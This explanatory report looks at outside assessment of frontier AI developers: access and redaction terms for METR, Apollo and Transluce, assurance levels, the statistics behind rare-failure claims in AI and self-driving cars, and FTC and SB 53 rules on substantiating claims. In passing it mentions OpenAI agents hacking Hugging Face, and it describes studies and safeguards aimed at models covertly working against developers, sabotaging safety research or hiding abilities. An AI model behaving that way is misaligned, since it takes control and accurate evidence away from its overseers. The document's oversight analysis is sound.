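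The investigation gives a good reason to want inside access. As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at released models could reasonably argue that the pace of progress had barely changed, but the unreleased models make that case much harder to defend. METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, so the evidence apparently changed the minds of people who follow the subject closely.

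But outsiders can't examine most of that evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed much of what METR found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers advance. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to explain whether they depended on redacted material, and it included a table of which key evidence it could and could not discuss.

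METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations and that its researchers are unsure how to combine it. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. Another expert with the same data might have reached a different number, and readers can't tell how different it would be.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or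 missing key details.

METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research also each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system between July 21 and August 11. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose any redactions. These terms are worse for readers than Anthropic's, because readers can't allow for redactions they don't know about. METR and Redwood expected more transparency in future work.

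In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16 the company announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which includes rules on access, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication.

| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
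| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets priorities within the chosen run; a wider study of monitoring still needs agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

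The publication terms are better than those of the summer pilot. As thezvi quotes them, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain redactions as essential to the agreement.

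Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. This rule protects OpenAI against mistaken gossip, but it also lets the company block evidence that is least likely to appear in documents, such as an engineer's account of a skipped safety check.

OpenAI also influences which employees Apollo hears from. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the list. At Anthropic, METR could privately contact volunteers and other employees. The calculation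 about 20 interviews applies only if the company doesn't choose the interviewees, because it could leave out anyone likely to contradict it.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually detailed terms for outside access. Under these terms, Transluce staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw reasoning. They can also review selected alignment tests, many past transcripts and safety case documents. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

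The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in Transluce's agreement. In September a model still in training reached the internet, so the public has good reason to want evidence about models before their release. Transluce can give the full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee has authority over OpenAI, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance.

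Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read staff discussions on OpenAI's internal Slack. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident until it fired him and two colleagues. He said the terms showed that OpenAI was quietly abandoning Altman's promise. OpenAI responded that embedded assessments have no common standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

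The critics are right that the terms fall short of the promise. thezvi also observes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which would require reading internal decisions as well as testing models. But no law required OpenAI to let the four groups in, and their findings could still be valuable. However, on December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models might act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it.

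### Independence and secrecy

An assessor's independence depends partly on who pays. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

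Assessors can have conflicts of interest even when they refuse payment. OpenAI considered buying one assessor, Goodfire, for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that thezvi cites, but Goodfire declined. A nonprofit that takes no fee still needs the developer's permission to return, so it has a reason not to anger the developer. METR's October review suggests that assessors can still be critical under this pressure, since METR sharply criticised Anthropic's methods while depending on its cooperation.

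An outside team also has to be large enough for the job. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who welcomed this step but argued that six people can't audit a frontier AI lab because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would leave some areas unexamined. A report from such a team can establish the problems it found, but it is weak evidence that there are no others unless it lists which areas the team examined.

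Developers have real reasons for secrecy. According to Reuters reporting carried by CNA, they fear that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, and METR accepted Anthropic's commercial reasons for its 2025 redactions. Detailed descriptions of safeguards could also help attackers. But *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) points out that limited access makes it easier for developers to misrepresent their systems, and that companies commonly justify those limits by citing trade secrets, privacy and security. Developers can also give these reasons simply because they are convenient.

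Commercial secrecy can justify hiding a training method from the public. It is a much weaker reason to hide the method from an assessor who has signed a nondisclosure agreement and works on the company's own devices, and it can't justify hiding that something was redacted. The developer's reasons for redacting look stronger when the assessor has seen the hidden material and agrees that publishing it would do harm, as METR did in 2025.

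### Levels of assurance

These arrangements differ so much that "independently assessed" conveys very little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Auditors at AAL-3 and AAL-4 would rely even less on trust, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. The researchers consider these two levels not yet feasible,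 technically or organisationally.

By these descriptions, METR's 2025 review is close to AAL-1, because METR relied on answers it could barely check. Its later investigation of research at Anthropic, which used internal data from across the company, comes closer to AAL-2. OpenAI's four projects mix features of both. They offer non-public material, but each covers a narrow subject, so even together they don't cover the whole company.

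The proposal also calls for auditors to disclose financial ties, for cooling-off periods between jobs at auditors and developers, and for a body that oversees the auditors. Several of its authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably gain work from such a system. They know its practical obstacles better than most, though, and the paper criticises current assessments, including the kind their organisations carry out.

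Vishwarupe and colleagues instead propose a standard for published research. They want NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, to require every relevant paper to list its safety claims, along with the scope of each claim and the material needed to check it. The list would follow STREAM, an existing standard for reporting evaluations. A paper's authors would choose one of three disclosure tiers for each claim, and reviewers could challenge the choice.

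| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release creates no serious risk | Prompts, code, grading rules and model version, enough to rerun the test | A full empirical conclusion |
| Controlled | Public release is risky, but confidential review is possible | Everything to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and a summary to the public | A strong but qualified conclusion |
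| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A statement of the claim and why nobody can review the evidence | Context only, and never a conclusion that a model is below a danger threshold or safe to release |

The rule distinguishes results from conclusions about safety. A paper could report that a model refused 94% of harmful prompts without triggering the rule, but it would need evidence at the right tier to conclude from that figure that the model was safe to release. The rule would cover models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and any paper that tests for certain dangerous abilities, whatever the model's size.

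The rule does not cover most of developers' safety claims, because they appear in system cards and risk reports, which no conference reviews. A company could avoid the rule by publishing a blog post. Developers could still adopt the restricted tier voluntarily in their own documents. A company that would not let any outsider see its evidence for "low risk" could then describe its tests but not use them to argue that the model was safe enough to release.

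## How much testing does a claim of rare failure need?

An outsider who can see all of a developer's evidence must still judge whether there is enough. This is hardest for claims that failures are rare, such as that a chatbot rarely hallucinates (states something false as if it were fact), an assistant is 99% accurate, or an agent reliably finishes its tasks. The lower the claimed failure rate, the more testing is needed to support it.

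### Failures out of what?

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of chances to fail. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes only 37% of its 100-step tasks if one wrong step ruins a task and errors are independent. To finish 99% of these tasks, it could fail on no more than about one step in 10,000.

The rate also depends on what counts as a failure and which inputs the tester used, so a developer's claim can differ widely from another tester's result. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its Lexis+ AI, and its rival Thomson Reuters said that its tools avoided hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 legal questions to these products, registering the questions in advance so that they could not select those that produced the most errors. Lexis+ AI and Thomson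 Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research on about 33%.

The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. LexisNexis's claim holds only under a much narrower definition, which treats an answer as free of hallucination if its links lead to real documents. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered a real case decided by another judge. Thomson Reuters executives used two other definitions, one apparently covering only invented cases and laws and the other covering any plausible answer that was completely false.

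Products with the same 17% hallucination rate can also perform very differently. Ask Practical Law AI refused to answer or gave no supporting sources for more than 60% of the questions. More than two in five of the answers it completed were hallucinated, compared with about one in five for Lexis+ AI.

Nearly half of the questions concerned recent or regional differences in the law or contained a false premise, so a lawyer who mostly looks up settled points would probably see fewer errors. With only 202 questions, the 95% interval around 17% runs from about 12% to 23%. Still, a single hallucination refutes the advertised claim of zero. The figures are now out of date, because LexisNexis released a second version of its tool after the test. The company also said that it had promised hallucination-free links, "not perfection".

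### The rule of three

A single failure can refute a claim that a system never fails, but successful tests, however many, can only show that its failure rate is probably below some limit.

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it gets through all of them without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

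(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

A developer that runs 1,000 trials without a failure can rule out rates above about 0.3%. At a million uses a day, a rate of 0.3% means 3,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that.

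| Claimed failure rate | Clean trials needed | Failures per day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 0.1 |

If the test turns up one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and with two it rises to about 6.3/*n*.

Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarises patient records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. To support that claim by the rule of three, the company would have needed about 300,000 summaries without a severe error, each checked by someone able to spot such errors. The checking would also have had to be extremely accurate, because a reviewer who wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 sound summaries would raise about 100 false alarms for every real error at the advertised rate. The Texas attorney general concluded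 that the figures were likely inaccurate and reached a settlement with Pieces in 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing.

Claims about common errors need much less evidence than claims about rare ones. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's error rate fell from 8.8% to 6.2%. A test with about 1,600 responses from each version would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If the initial error rate were 1 in 100,000, detecting the same proportional drop would take about 15 million responses from each version.

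OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks was large enough to show that GPT-6 Astra seriously misbehaved less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But a catastrophic act that Astra commits once in 100,000 tasks would have had a 58% chance of never appearing in the replay. OpenAI's 0% results for Astra in other tests have the same limit, since a 0% result from 300 runs is compatible with a true rate of 1%.

### Repeated trials and adversaries

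The rule of three requires independent trials that resemble real use. Suppose a tester runs 50 prompts 20 times each and sees no failures. If the model either always or never fails on a given prompt, the tester has only 50 independent trials, and the bound is about 6%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent trials.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while a human supervises. Tesla's *Article 39* page reports more than 230,000 FSD tests on fixed routes in six European cities, with no safety-critical events. If the tests were independent, the 95% upper bound on the event rate would be about one in 77,000 tests. But a car on a fixed route meets the same traffic lights and roundabouts repeatedly, and handling one roundabout 100 times shows little about how it would handle a different one. If the tests covered 500 distinct places, for example,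 and the outcome depended only on the place, the bound would be 0.6%, about 460 times higher. Tesla also reports an overall pass rate above 99%, so up to about 2,300 tests could have failed. The report of zero safety-critical events therefore depends on how Tesla defines the term.

A failure rate estimated from random prompts doesn't hold against an attacker, who chooses prompts deliberately. Suppose one prompt in ten million makes a model give dangerous instructions. A developer that tries a million random prompts has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. But someone who finds the dangerous prompt can send it every day and post it online, and the failure rate for people who use it is then close to 100%. A developer can report how long skilled attackers searched without success, but that result can't be converted into failures per million uses.

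Failures can also cluster in ordinary use, because everyone uses copies of the same model. A flaw that affects a common question can mislead thousands of people in one day, even if the average rate over a year looks low.

### How many miles would a car need?

Self-driving cars are the best-known case of trying to show through real use that failures are rare. Kalra and Paddock calculated the distance needed in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND. US drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet is no worse, it would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which is three divided by that rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

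| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than for human drivers, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row is much higher because precision depends on the number of failures, not the number of miles. The 95% margin of error on a count of *x* events is about 1.96/√*x* of the count, so a margin of 20% requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. A safer car has to drive more miles to reach that number. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

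### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since nearly reached RAND's first figure, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its figures imply about three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. The usual 95% interval around a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%, if the human figure is right. Injury crashes of any severity were 82% lower, based on about 183 crashes.

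The human crash rate needs the most care. Waymo takes police-reported crashes from the counties where it operates, keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road it uses, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It adjusts the count of injury crashes upwards because an estimated 32% are never reported to police. It doesn't adjust the counts of serious-injury or airbag crashes, which probably understates how often people have them.

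These choices can matter more than the cars' own performance. Waymo's injury crash rates are similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Los Angeles (0.86), but the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49, so Waymo's rate is 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 65% lower in Los Angeles. The unit can also mislead. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company that counted its own crashed vehicles and compared them with the 1.9 would make its fleet look 70% worse than it is.

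Waymo's own researchers did much of this work, but outsiders can check it. The company publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes, which anyone can match to the reports it must file with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. It has also published its method in peer-reviewed journals. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early study from this work, which found an 80% reduction in injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The reduction has stayed about the same while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold, which is a good reason to trust the track record.

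Waymo says it has too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone. It also pools data from all its software versions, so the average may not describe the current one. The human baseline includes drunk drivers and old cars, but a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles still found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for people driving recent models.

An impressive percentage can be weak evidence when few failures were expected. Waymo's page shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta. When Waymo (2026) announced results there after 5.4 million miles, it estimated that typical drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have had about a 30% chance of having none.

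### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla has data from far more miles than Waymo, but its evidence of safety is much weaker. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* reports the company's October 2026 figures for North America. Over 12 months, cars using FSD drove 9.48 billion miles and had 1,579 major collisions, in which an airbag or another restraint deployed. That is one per 6.0 million miles, about nine times the distance Tesla estimates for the average US vehicle. With so many collisions, the margin of error on the FSD rate is about 5%, and the objections are to what Tesla compares that rate with.

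Reuters (2026) investigated an earlier version of the claim, in which Tesla executives said that FSD was ten times safer than human drivers. Tesla had compared its own airbag crashes with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, recalculated the figure using only airbag crashes for both groups and got a factor of about three. He did not accept this as FSD's real benefit either. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for the average US vehicle, and newer cars of most brands have safety features that older ones lack.

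Tesla replies that the towing data is the closest federal match for the severity of its major collisions. It also argues that the most direct comparison is between Teslas with FSD on and Teslas that people drive themselves, since both use the same sensors and reporting. That baseline is better and answers most of the objection about age and all of the objection about towing, but it cuts the October advantage from a factor of nine to about three.

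Even then, drivers decide when to turn FSD on. According to Tesla's mileage counter, about 40% of FSD miles are in cities. Suppose a Tesla has one major collision per five million highway miles and one per million city miles, whether FSD or a person is driving. If 60% of FSD miles but only 30% of manual miles were on highways, cars using FSD would go about 1.5 times as far between major collisions without being any safer.

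Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, adds that people who pay for FSD may be more careful drivers or live near better roads, and that FSD may be off in the worst conditions. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if it was active in the five seconds before the crash, whereas NHTSA's reporting window is 30 seconds. Tesla may therefore count some crashes that began under FSD as manual, which would understate FSD's crash rate and overstate the manual one. The worst crashes can also destroy the equipment that reports them, though this affects manual driving too.

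Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, concludes that nobody can learn anything useful about FSD's practical safety from the report. That goes a little far, because a threefold gap within the same fleet is hard to explain by road type alone. But the gap reflects a human and FSD working together, so it can't show how safe FSD would be on its own. Outsiders also can't separate the possible causes of the gap. Senator Markey's office (2026) complained in a June letter that NHTSA does not require manufacturers to report miles driven and that Tesla redacts details of its crashes.

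Tesla's driverless robotaxis provide cleaner evidence, because no driver is there to take over. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) reports 3.1 million miles between January and October with no injuries, where Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes. If that estimate is sound, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/9.1, or 33% of the human rate. This is good evidence that the robotaxis are safer than human drivers, but not that they are as safe as Waymo's, since a fleet with Waymo's injury rate would also have had no injury crashes over that distance about 12% of the time. Only 113,000 of the miles were in rain, far too few to support a claim about wet roads.

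### An equivalent record for a general-purpose model

A developer could publish something similar for a chatbot or agent, starting with the number of tasks people give it. Without usage figures, reports of AI incidents can't be turned into a failure rate, just as NHTSA's crash reports can't without mileage. The total would have to be split by type of use, because millions of successful email drafts are no evidence that a model gets medication doses right. The natural unit is a whole task, since users care whether the job was done properly.

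A model that handles a million tasks a day reaches 30 million in a month, enough in principle to support a claim of one failure in ten million. But the failures would be hard to find. An airbag leaves a record when it deploys, but a user may never notice a plausible wrong answer. Complaints would miss most such errors, so the developer would need to draw tasks at random and have qualified people check them. At five minutes each, 300,000 tasks would take 25,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work for one person. Checking 30 million would take 1,250 years.

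An AI monitor could do most of the checking for failures if the developer estimated its miss rate by planting known failures, as OpenAI does in some of its safety tests. Planted failures may be easier to notice than real ones, though, so human graders would still need to check a random sample of the tasks in which the monitor found no failure.

The record would also need a baseline. For a medical assistant, this might be how often doctors make errors of the same severity on the same questions, as judged by the same graders. Few professions keep such figures, so the developer would probably have to collect them. The developer would also have to account for the fact that people choose when to use the model, as drivers do with FSD, and may give it their easier problems.

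Each failure would need a severity rating and a record of which model version produced it. Conversations are private, so a developer couldn't publish them the way Waymo publishes its crash list. A third-party assessor could instead sample and grade the conversations, as long as the developer didn't choose which ones the assessor saw.

Such a record would cover ordinary use, and most of it would exist only after release. For deliberate misuse, the developer would have to report separately how many attacks it detected, how many succeeded, and how it looked for attacks it had missed.

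## What does the law require behind a public claim?

A company needs a lot of testing to support a claim that failures are rare. US advertising law requires it to have its evidence before it makes the claim. Securities law and the newer laws for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, work differently. Securities law has mattered more to Anthropic since it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

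### A reasonable basis before the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a company that makes an objective claim, meaning one that evidence could confirm or refute, also implies that it has a reasonable basis for the claim. Consumers would trust the claim less if they knew the company was guessing. A company without that basis therefore breaks the law even if its claim later turns out to be true.

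The law firm Arnold & Porter (2011) traces the rule to an FTC case against Pfizer. In 1974 the agency held that making an objective claim without a reasonable basis was deceptive. In 1977 it added that a company making a product claim implies it is not relying on "mere surmise or wishful thinking".

The FTC decides how much evidence a claim needs by weighing the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of producing the evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable. Ads that make health or safety claims usually need "competent and reliable scientific evidence", according to FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a copy of FTC guidance for small businesses. These factors favour strict treatment of many AI claims, because running a benchmark several times costs little compared with training a model, and a false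 claim about medical advice can injure people.

The FTC requires a company to have evidence for a claim before making it, but may consider evidence gathered later when deciding whether to bring a case, whether flaws in the original evidence mattered, and how broad an order should be. A developer that announces an error rate in September and first measures it in October has broken the rule, although the FTC would often drop the matter if the October test showed that the claim was true.

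### Test results and vague praise

A company that cites evidence in an advertisement must have at least that evidence. If it writes "tests prove", it needs tests that prove the claim. If it writes that two out of three doctors recommend a pain reliever, it needs a reliable survey of doctors. An advertisement can also imply more evidence than it mentions, and the company then needs the evidence that reasonable consumers would think it has. A benchmark score is a claim about a test, so the developer must at least have obtained that score on that test, under the conditions the developer describes.

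The law is much more lenient about puffery, or vague praise. The FTC's policy on deception (1983) is generally not to pursue obvious exaggerations that ordinary consumers would not take seriously. OpenAI's phrase "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" may count as puffery, because there is no agreed measure of either quality. Advertising law is therefore least likely to apply to the claims that are hardest for outsiders to check.

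Context can turn praise into a factual claim. In 2000 a US appeals court ruled on Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." in a lawsuit brought by Pizza Hut. The court held that the slogan alone was puffery, but that it became a factual claim when Papa John's paired it with advertisements comparing the two companies' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that the claim influenced buyers. OpenAI published the phrase "most intelligent" on the same page as a table of benchmark scores, so a rival could argue that the table gave the phrase a measurable meaning. The table's Artificial Analysis index, on which Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher, would then count against OpenAI.

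Under the FTC's deception policy, fine print may fail to correct a misleading headline. A footnote is therefore a weak defence for comparing scores from different harnesses, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra (99.9%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (7.8%).

### Workado's 98%

The FTC applied these rules to an AI accuracy claim in its case against Workado. The company sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built nor tuned the tool's model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis, trained it on research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT, and published it with their test results.

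The 98.3% result came from tests on academic text, but Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing. The company also advertised that the detector could recognise text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, although the students had trained it only on ChatGPT's. Workado did not test the detector on everyday writing or on text from those other models. When the students tested the model on non-academic text, its best accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%. It correctly identified only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

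When it announced the case, the FTC called the 53% an accuracy rate and compared the product to a coin toss. That was somewhat unfair, because the figure covers only AI-written texts. If the 74.5% came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model wrongly labeled about 4.2% of the human texts as AI-written, whereas a coin toss would mislabel half.

A teacher who relied on the detector would accuse many innocent students. If 100 of 1,000 essays were AI-written, the detector would catch about 53 of them and also flag about 38 of the 900 honest essays, so roughly two in five accusations would be wrong. A teacher told only that the detector was "98.3% accurate" would not expect that error rate.

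Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the final order took effect in August 2025. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, the company may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence, both when it first makes a claim and each time it repeats it. For each claim, Workado must keep:

- its test protocols, test data and statistical analyses
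- its reasons for thinking that the test data suit the way customers will use the product
- records of what it did to avoid overlap between training and test data
- any evidence it holds that contradicts the claim

Workado also had to email its customers about the settlement. The order lasts 20 years and imposes no fine, but each future violation could cost the company up to $53,088.

These duties let the FTC check Workado's evidence, but they do little to help anyone else check it. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a duty to post a summary of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The order as issued omits this duty, although one clause still refers to it. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing. The agency declined, saying its ban on unsupported claims and its record-keeping rules were enough.

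### Competent and reliable evidence for a general-purpose model

The Workado order defines competent and reliable evidence as tests or other research that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively and that their profession generally accepts as accurate. The order binds only Workado, but it is a good guide to what the FTC would expect of other AI companies. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) cautions that the standard for AI performance claims is still developing and predicts that it will require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

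Workado advertised a result from one kind of text to people who used another. Developers of general-purpose models face this problem with almost every benchmark, because customers use the models for so many things. A developer can avoid it by making a narrow claim. It needs a sound run of GPQA Diamond and a clear statement of the settings to say that a model answers 88% of the test's questions correctly, but it needs a sample of the tasks customers actually give the model to say that the model makes fewer mistakes.

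OpenAI based its December 2025 claim about ChatGPT's lower error rate on responses measured with web search on and reasoning at its maximum. If most customers use other settings, a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence about those.

The order also requires Workado to consider the whole body of relevant evidence, which would count against selective reporting. Under the same requirement, a developer that tested 27 variants and advertised the best score would have to consider the other 26 scores. It would also have to consider tests on which the model did badly, at least those that measured the same ability.

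A benchmark's standing in the profession can change within months, as SWE-Bench Pro's did between February and July 2026. A developer that advertised a score in March could have pointed to accepted practice, but would have had a harder time if it repeated the advertisement in August, because a company may need timely evidence each time it repeats a claim, as the FTC's order against Workado requires.

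Kelley Drye's *Advertising and Marketing Standards* advises companies to tailor tests to the claim and to rely on results significant at the 95% confidence level. A three-point lead on GPQA Diamond would need a paired comparison to meet that standard.

The cost of evidence is one of the FTC's factors, but it is a poor excuse for advertising a precise error rate without enough testing, since the company chose the number. A developer that claims one error in 100,000 answers might argue that checking 300,000 of them is too expensive. If it can afford to check only 3,000 and finds no errors, it can advertise a rate below one in 1,000 instead.

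It is less clear how far the rule covers system cards and risk reports. To call a statement deceptive, the FTC must show that it could affect consumers' decisions. A claim that an agent resists prompt injection would matter to a business considering buying the agent. A claim that a model is unlikely to sabotage its developer might not affect anyone's decision to subscribe, even though a false one could endanger people who aren't customers.

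The FTC may soon have to take a position on such statements. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios reported later that month that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. These demands are not findings that either company broke the law. By policy, the FTC keeps most inquiries into a company's evidence private until they end, so the public may learn little before the agency brings a case or drops the matter.

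### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some of the safety claims that advertising law may miss. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about such risks, how a developer manages them, and whether a large developer is following its framework.

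SB 53 is easier on developers than the FTC's rule in one respect. The FTC can win a case by showing that a company had no reasonable basis for its claim. Under SB 53, the state has to show that the statement was false or misleading, and the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that had not tested its model would still struggle to show that calling it safe was reasonable.

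In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI placed in that category, but the Midas Project said the company did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

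Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, quotes the introduction to OpenAI's safety report, where the company says it is "activating associated safeguards". On page 29 of the report, OpenAI acknowledges that its measures may not appear to meet the standard in its safety framework. The company told Fortune that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous". OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods.

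OpenAI's defence is weak as an account of risk. The company also said that it had no robust way to measure that kind of autonomy, so it could not be confident that the safeguards were unnecessary. The defence is stronger legally, because ambiguous wording helps a company argue that it acted in good faith, and the note on page 29 makes it harder to say that OpenAI hid the problem. Two outside critics, thezvi and former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. SB 53 leaves enforcement to the state attorney general, so no independent body settles such disputes before a release.

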